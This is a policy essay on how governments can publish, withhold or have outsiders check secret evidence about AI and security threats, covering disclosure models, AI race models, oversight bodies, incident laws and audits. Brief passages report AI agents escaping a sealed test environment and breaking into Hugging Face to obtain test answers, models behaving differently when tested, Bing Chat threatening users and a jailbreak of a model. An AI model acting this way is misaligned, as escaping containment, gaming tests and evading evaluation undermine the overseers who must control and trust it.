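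The disclosures did not deter Putin. They may have made his pretexts less convincing, but nobody can measure how many people would otherwise have believed a staged attack. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that releasing intelligence beforehand seemed more effective than correcting false stories afterwards, but questions how well it worked. It also mentions the danger of crying wolf. If Putin had called off the invasion because of the warnings, many people would have concluded that they were false.

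The agencies were badly wrong about what would happen next. American intelligence agencies predicted that Kyiv would fall within a week or two, and the CIA was already planning to support an insurgency against the Russian occupiers (The Intercept, 2022). Publishing that forecast would probably not have corrected it, because many independent military analysts also expected a quick Russian victory.

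### The bird flu papers

Publishing evidence about Putin's plans could have exposed a source. In a dispute over bird flu research that began in 2011, officials feared that readers would repeat the experiments. Two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start spreading between mammals, and publishing their proof that it could meant publishing part of the method for making it spread.

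The American government had helped pay for the work. In December 2011 its biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the details would still receive them. But nobody had a working system for choosing these recipients or for stopping them from passing the details on.

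In January 2012 leading flu researchers paused such experiments for sixty days, a pause that eventually lasted about a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the advisory board read revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had meanwhile insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his manuscript to *Science*, and he applied under protest.

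The board changed its position partly because the revised papers made the danger look smaller. Fouchier had called his virus probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make, but his revised paper made clear that the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died. For several months, the public had heard the alarming conclusion without the details that qualified it. The board also learned that health officials could use the results to look for dangerous changes in wild strains, although some scientists doubted that many countries could do so.

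Nobody is known to have used the papers to cause harm. This is only weak evidence that publication was safe, because few groups have both the skill to repeat the work and a wish to start a pandemic. The six members who voted against Fouchier's paper could also point out that a journal can't take back a published method.

With AI models, the result is usually easier to separate from the method. Customers could learn that AISI had jailbroken Fable, for example, without seeing the prompts it used.

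### What silence implies

When officials publish nothing, their silence may still be informative. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows a product's quality, can prove it for free and wants buyers to think well of the product. A seller with the best product will prove it. Buyers then know that silent sellers have something worse, so the seller with the next-best product gains by proving its quality too. This continues until only sellers of the worst products stay silent.

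The same reasoning applies to a government that wants people to believe in a threat. If publication has no drawbacks, a government with strong evidence publishes it, so silence suggests that the evidence is weak. But publication usually has a drawback, such as losing a source. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a disclosure cost to this kind of model in 1983.

Suppose the strength of the evidence is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Officials gain one point for each point of strength that readers believe in, and publication costs them c points. Officials stay silent if their evidence is weaker than some cut-off, t. Readers who hear nothing know that the strength is between 0 and t, so they assume the average, t/2. Officials whose evidence is exactly at the cut-off must do equally well either way. They get t − c by publishing and t/2 by staying silent:

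**t − c = t/2, so t = 2c**

If officials lose 20 points by publishing, they hide evidence weaker than 40, and readers take silence to mean an average strength of 20. Officials with evidence of 50 get 30 points by publishing and 20 by staying silent, so they publish. Officials with evidence of 30 would get only 10 by publishing, so they don't. If officials lose 50 points by publishing, the cut-off is 100 and nobody publishes. Readers then learn nothing from silence and assume an average of 50, just as they did before.

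The model assumes that officials have evidence, can't forge it and want readers to believe in the threat as much as possible. It also assumes that readers know all this, know how much harm publication would do and draw the right conclusion from silence. Perhaps its least realistic assumption is that publishing strong evidence does the same harm as publishing weak evidence. The best evidence about a rival's intent may come from an agent close to its leader, and publishing it could expose the agent.

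Suppose that publishing evidence stronger than 80 costs 90 points, while weaker evidence still costs 20. Officials with the strongest evidence now stay silent along with those who have little. The silent group includes everyone from 0 to t and from 80 to 100, so the cut-off satisfies

**t − 20 = (t²/2 + 20 × 90) ÷ (t + 20)**

This gives a cut-off of about 66, and readers now infer from silence an average strength of about 46, close to the 50 they would have assumed anyway.

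Officials' silence about a rival leader's plans is therefore weak evidence of anything, but their silence about how Fable compares with other models is more informative, because they could have published a yes or no with little harm. Perhaps the comparison didn't support the order, or nobody had made it. Or officials may not have cared whether the public believed them, since they could issue the order without persuading anyone.

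### When it is dangerous to know a rival's progress

Publication can also change how carefully rivals behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

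For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

When everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the leader's advantage, d. The follower can win only with a safety level more than d below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s and enmity is e, the follower gets at most s − d by winning this way and (1 − e) × s by letting the leader win. So the leader can raise its safety only to

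**s = d/e**

before the follower has a reason to cut corners and overtake it. With an enmity of 1 and an advantage of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if that capability is low. Since the most capable team wins, disaster is likely only if all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, disaster is likely whenever the top two teams are close in capability, even if both are highly capable. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and capability matters much less than risk-taking, as in the table's last column.

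According to this model, announcing that China's AI is only months behind America's could make developers in both countries less careful. But the model's teams know the true range of capabilities, so they don't consistently overestimate their rivals, an error that mattered during the Second World War and the Cold War. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's remark that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

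The model also includes luck, so the team with the highest score doesn't always win. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when luck matters a lot (a "decisiveness" of 1) and 99% when it hardly matters (a decisiveness of 10). States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. The first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge in this model, which reverses much of the earlier result.

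In newer models, rivals can react to each other over time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point, because the one that stops first knows the other will follow. If detection is slow enough, both may continue until disaster strikes. But faster detection can also do harm when the firms only partly trust each other. Each then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. Even faster detection solves this problem.

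In a second model, firms can pause and resume. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their internal capabilities, because a firm that breaks the pause can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Both papers are about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

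The content of what officials publish matters as well as the amount. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which states that are certain superintelligence is possible are more inclined to race, while moderate uncertainty makes a mutual pause rational in more circumstances. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If governments behave similarly, telling China that it is losing could make its developers less careful. Governments may behave differently, though, because they have many more advisers than a participant in an experiment.

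Evidence that a technology endangers everyone should have a different effect from evidence that a rival is close. In the second model by Fudenberg and Koh, a high enough risk of disaster rules out unrestrained racing, because each firm would rather slow down than lose everything. The firms in the model already know the risk, but governments would have to convince each other of it, and a warning from a competitor looks much like an attempt to slow its rival down.

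Public claims of progress can mislead too. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) mentions research on firms that reveal their progress to look strong or to scare competitors into quitting. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles had a similar purpose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing can itself cause secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks of the race.

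### How much evidence AI policy should wait for

Even if a government published everything, people would disagree about how much evidence it needs before it acts. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that "highly committal" policies should meet "a high evidentiary standard" because major laws may otherwise do more harm than good. It also acknowledges that scientists understand AI's risks poorly, and calls for more research. A later article by Bommasani and others, described in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, also urges policymakers to help scientists reach a consensus.

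*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a high standard of evidence can stop governments from gathering what they need to meet it. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure, and unprecedented ones leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of exploding on each flight would survive nine flights 39% of the time, so the nine successes were weak evidence that Challenger was safe.

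Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more proof to delay regulation for years. They also object that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article had company ties it didn't list. The article was later updated with a note that several had unlisted affiliations. Such ties are a reason to read the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

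"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The paper argues that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt a process rule that would produce better evidence. It proposes fifteen process measures, including registering frontier models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Authorities would get the full documents and the public would get redacted versions.

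An invented example shows why the two kinds of rule need different amounts of evidence. Suppose a restriction would cost $5 billion and prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. The restriction is worthwhile if the disaster's probability is above 5%, but officials put it at only 4%. They also think that better reporting would show the true figure to be either 1% (with a 70% chance) or 11% (with a 30% chance). If it turns out to be 11%, the restriction saves $11 billion of expected damage for $5 billion. The reports are therefore worth

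**0.3 × ($11 billion − $5 billion) = $1.8 billion**

If the reports are accurate and arrive in time, a $50 million reporting rule would be an excellent investment, even though the evidence doesn't yet justify the restriction.

Casper and colleagues think registration imposes almost no burden, since at worst it creates some unnecessary paperwork. They are probably right about simple registration, but a government office that collects full reports on dangerous abilities and security measures from every developer becomes an attractive target for foreign spies.

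The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts guided the report, which recommends no particular policy. But it finds that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to behave differently in use. This weakens the case for waiting, because further tests may not provide conclusive data.

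*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts simulations, attempts to break a system and lessons from other industries as evidence, in addition to past harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers as a source of evidence. So there is more agreement about collecting evidence than about how much of it should trigger a restriction.

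The June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos was a substantive rule by this definition, and a highly committal one for the customers who lost access. Both groups of researchers wrote before the order but would have reason to demand careful evidence for one like it. A high standard of evidence protects people only if someone other than the officials who apply it can check whether they have met it.

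## Ways to check secret evidence without publishing it

Governments already let some people outside an agency check its secret assessments. The arrangements differ mainly in how much the checkers see and whether officials can ignore their findings.

| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Members and cleared staff, if agencies hand it over | Public claims that go beyond the files | Anything in files they don't get | Congress on money; usually the president on documents |
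| Judges reading in private | A judge, sometimes also a cleared lawyer | Unsourced or weak claims | Facts the government left out | The court, in that case only |
| Cleared outside panel | Its members | Exaggerated benefits, poor reasoning | Anything outside its remit | The officials it advises |
| Rival team of analysts | A second group inside government | Unexamined assumptions | False reports that both teams believe | The agency head or president |
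| Unclassified summary with dissents | Everyone, in part | Speeches that contradict the summary | Errors in the withheld evidence | The officials who approve the text |
| Order that lapses | Officials who must renew it | Restrictions that are no longer useful | A bad reason that officials repeat | Officials, unless Congress has to vote |
| Scored forecasts | Scorers now, everyone later | Overconfidence | Misjudged chances of rare disasters | Nobody, since events settle the score |
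| Shared testing | Another government's testers | Faulty tests | Flaws in methods that both use | Each government, on its own policy |

### Congress and its subpoenas

The Senate and House set up their intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after investigators found that the agencies had spied on Americans and plotted to kill foreign leaders. The committees' most thorough check of a secret claim concerned the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects. The CIA had said its brutal methods produced life-saving intelligence that it could not have obtained otherwise. Senate staff checked this claim against more than six million pages of the agency's records and concluded that it was inaccurate. The CIA disputed parts of their report, and Republican members objected that the staff had not interviewed the officials involved. The staff took more than three years, and the Senate committee published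 a summary of about 500 pages two years later, in December 2014, almost six years after the interrogation programme had ended.

The staff could do this because the CIA let them search its records. When officials refuse, as they did with the memo about Nvidia, a committee can issue a subpoena or try to cut the agency's budget. But a lawsuit over a subpoena can outlast the two-year Congress that issued it. Each chamber can also vote to publish classified information over the president's objection, though neither is known to have done so.

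The majority party controls congressional subpoenas, and Democrats will take over both chambers in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. According to Lau and colleagues, they have promised to investigate the administration's chip exports, Nvidia's leadership and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. The new committee chairs will have more reason than their predecessors to press for the Nvidia memo, but also to release only the parts that embarrass the president.

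### Judges who read the file

In 2008 the D.C. Circuit examined the classified case for holding Huzaifa Parhat, a Uighur from China, at Guantánamo Bay. The government argued that its claims were reliable because they appeared in at least three documents. The judges found that the documents did not show where the claims came from, so they might all have repeated a single source. The court told the government to release Parhat, transfer him or hold a new hearing.

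Judges do worse when they hear from only one side. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves wiretaps in secret, authorised four rounds of surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least seventeen significant errors or omissions in the applications. Some of the omitted information cast doubt on an important source, and the judges could not have discovered it by reading the applications more carefully.

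Britain uses special advocates, cleared lawyers who challenge secret evidence on behalf of the person it concerns. Once they have read the evidence, they generally cannot discuss the case with that person, so they may never learn, for example, that he was in hospital on the day of a supposed meeting. In a dispute about an AI model, a cleared engineer, like the independent expert TikTok asked for, might be more useful than a lawyer. Congress would first have to let courts review export-control orders.

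### Outside panels and rival teams

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. Officials replied that the agency's surveillance programmes had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body of five members with security clearances, examined the secret cases. In January 2014 it reported finding no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The board could publish this finding without exposing any operation. Readers had to trust the board's members, as they had with the 1996 encryption panel, but the members had not run the programme they were judging.

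A president can disable such a panel by removing its members. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the board, which left one, too few to act as a board. Fixed terms and a law against dismissing members without cause would make this harder, if the courts upheld them.

Rival teams are easier to set up because their members already work for the government, but the choice of members can decide the answer, as it largely did with Team B. American officials used a smaller team in 2011, before the raid on Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan. Some of the analysts who had found the house were at least 90% sure that he lived there. A few others, who had not worked on the case, looked for different explanations, and one put the chance at 40%. Bin Laden was there, so their doubts made the estimate less accurate, but they also showed President Obama how circumstantial the evidence was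 before he approved the raid. An agency could reduce the bias by appointing two rival teams, one to argue that the danger is greater than the official estimate and one to argue that it is smaller.

### Public summaries and expiry dates

A summary can include dissents and still mislead. In December 2007 the intelligence agencies published the main findings of an estimate on Iran, which judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. They added that the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole programme. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" to exclude Iran's open uranium enrichment, although producing enriched uranium is among the hardest parts of building a bomb. The definition should have been in the first sentence, because many people who heard the headline thought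 Iran had given up its route to a bomb.

Congress can require publication. In 2023 it unanimously ordered the director of national intelligence to declassify, within ninety days, what the agencies knew about possible links between a laboratory in Wuhan and COVID-19. The report showed which agencies favoured a natural origin, which favoured a laboratory accident and which were undecided, so officials could not credibly claim afterwards that the agencies agreed. It contained too little evidence for readers to judge which agencies were right.

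An expiry date makes officials review a restriction. The Commerce Department has a category of temporary export controls that end after a year unless it extends them or moves the technology to a permanent list. It used one in January 2020 for AI software that analyses satellite images. Sixty days would be more sensible than a year for a frontier model, because a competitor may match it within months.

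Renewal can become a formality, though. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year since. Expiry worked better for the telephone records, because Congress had to vote. The legal authority lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress restored it in a form that ended the bulk collection. Officials who renew a restriction on an AI model could at least be required to publish what they have learned since the last renewal.

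### Scoring forecasts

The Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, tested ways to make forecasts more accurate. From 2011 to 2015 it ran a tournament of about 500 questions, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. Five university-led teams recruited volunteers and submitted probabilities every day. IARPA calculated each team's Brier score and compared it with the score of a control group, whose forecasts it simply averaged.

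The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat the control group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams. The project assigned volunteers at random to different ways of working, so it could measure what helped. An hour or less of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and working in teams helped too. Each year the project grouped the most accurate 2% together as "superforecasters". Most of them stayed well ahead in later years, which would be very unlikely if they had only been lucky.

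The project also improved on the plain average by pushing it towards 0% or 100%. Suppose five people start at 50%, and each then sees a different, independent clue that would move anyone to 70%. Their average is 70%. But each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who saw all five would have odds of

**(7/3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1**

or about 99%. People who read the same newspapers share many clues, so the project made a smaller adjustment than this.

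A newspaper column in 2013 reported that the superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret reports. Later reviewers traced much of this gap to the way the organisers combined the forecasts. The analysts had traded in an internal prediction market, and volunteers who used a similar market did about as well. The volunteers had only public information, so secret evidence apparently added little on questions whose answers would be in the news within a year or so. It probably matters more for whether a hidden laboratory exists, but IARPA could hardly score forecasts on that question if nobody ever found out the answer.

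An agency can keep a forecast secret and later prove that it did not change the text. It should first add random characters to the text, or outsiders could guess likely wordings until one matched. It then runs the text through a standard formula that produces a short code, called a hash, and publishes the code. When the agency releases the full text, anyone can rerun the formula and check that the codes match. The agency would also have to promise to release every forecast on a fixed date, so that it could not reveal only its successes. Officials who restrict an AI model could record, for example, an 80% chance that no freely available model will match it within six months. They would know by then whether one had, much sooner than most Cold War analysts could check their forecasts.

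### Tests by more than one government

The American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and published their findings. A second team is less likely to repeat the first team's scoring mistakes if it uses its own tasks and software, so the two teams should share results before methods.

If Washington delays AISI's access to American models again, Europe may be another source of information. The EU's AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries that sign agreements to protect it (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). Under such an agreement, American officials could compare their secret findings with Europe's.

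### What developers have to disclose

Officials have less need to cite secret evidence about a model if its developer has already published good evidence. The main source of published evidence is the system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Fable's system card, for example, disclosed that AISI had found a jailbreak. But the developer writes the card and chooses most of the tests.

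California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. Developers may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The federal government does not meet this standard for its own testing framework.

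The rules on incidents are weaker. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from public-records requests. The public gets a yearly summary, first due on 1 January 2027. CalMatters (2025) noted that the summary will not identify the models involved.

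In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to get the answers to the test. A state official said this "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local (2026). Arnold and Llerena explain that this is plausible because three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Officials would often need a report to find out whether an incident met all the conditions for this fourth kind. New York and Illinois use the same definition in laws that take effect in January 2027.

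Most of what the public knows about the break-in comes from OpenAI and from two research groups it invited in, METR and Redwood Research. The groups agreed to examine only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. They could therefore establish much of what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

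*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a simpler trigger. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", an argument with evidence that the model does not pose a serious threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument, and the developer would have to report it to the government within 24 hours. If OpenAI had claimed that its test environment would contain its agents, their escape would have counted as an incident. But the proposal covers only models already released to the public, and one of the two models behind the break-in had not been released.

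### Who audits the developers

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring audits. Its SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report most critical incidents, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. Tam's *United States* notes that the yearly independent audits do not begin until 2028. They check compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised without learning whether the tests were any good.

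Two California laws signed in September 2026 require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. They also bar auditors from auditing their own earlier work or having a financial interest that would impair their judgement. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations, not yet law, that would make independent testing mandatory and let the state order emergency shutdowns (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)).

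Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, promising internal controls and outside audits. On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying it out, CNA (2026) reported. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The auditors may therefore start work before they have standards to check against. None of the announced milestones requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

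In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai asks who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026). Her firm sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the question is a good one, because under the accord the companies hire the auditors themselves, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) suggests that the government place its own auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. They would see more than auditors who visit once a year and would not depend on the company for their pay.

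### Bills in Congress

Congress could make some of this mandatory. Three House bills would give the government or outside auditors more evidence about frontier models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the first two in the table, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the third.

| Bill | Main requirement | Important limit |
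|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Outside audits, public reports on risk and incident reporting | As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own rules on these subjects |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident reports to Homeland Security within 15 days; power to order a shutdown | Excludes incidents during structured testing and systems not offered to others |
| American AI Security Act | NSA review before release, for up to 60 days | The developer may release the model if the review runs late |

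The second bill was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill's definition would probably exclude that incident. Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws, but her Republican co-author has not accepted the changes.

None of the three bills had become law by early December, and any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January has to be reintroduced. The Democratic majorities improve the chances of an audit law, but President Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which would require support from about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

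### A one-page summary of a secret finding

Officials could publish a useful summary without waiting for any of these bills to pass. Suppose a classified test finds that Heron, the invented model, gives serious help to someone attacking a town's water supply. The evidence is the same forty trials as before, which the testers have also repeated with the best model anyone can download.

| | What the page could state | What it would omit |
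|---|---|---|
| Claim | With a stolen password, Heron can take over the controls of a small water company that nobody is monitoring | The make of the control system and the flaw Heron used |
| Type of test | Forty attempts on a replica, with a working password and no defenders; nine succeeded | The prompts, the logs and the layout of the replica |
| Comparison | The best freely downloadable model succeeded in two of forty | That model's name |
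| Likelihood | Heron is likely (55–80%) to let an unskilled attacker do the same to a real company of this kind | Any intelligence about who might try |
| Confidence | Moderate, because the testers used only one replica | The agencies' sources |
| Dissent | One of three reviewers thinks a real company's staff would have stopped every attempt | The reviewer's name |
| Expiry | The restriction on Heron ends in sixty days unless officials repeat both tests and publish a new page | The tasks in the next test |

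A statistician could work out from this page that, with only forty trials, Heron's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in eight to three in eight. The comparison between the two models is firmer, because if the eleven successes had fallen at random between them, Heron would have had nine or more only about 2% of the time. Water companies would learn that they should change their passwords and watch their networks. The page would show criminals only that a stolen password is useful, which they already know. If a minister announced that an AI model had attacked a real water company, a journalist could use the page to correct the claim.

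Readers would still have to trust that the page matches the file. A judge or a cleared committee staffer could read both and certify that the page omits nothing that would make the finding look weaker, which nobody did for the 2002 white paper on Iraq.

The page would be harder to write if the evidence came from an informant in a criminal gang already using Heron, because even naming the type of evidence could get the informant killed. Officials could publish the test results and tell only the intelligence committees about the gang, as long as the public page did not claim the test was their only reason.

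Suppose that sixty days later, the best downloadable model succeeds in eight of forty trials. Heron is as dangerous as before, but restricting it no longer keeps much from an attacker. Officials should let the restriction lapse and focus on protecting the water companies.
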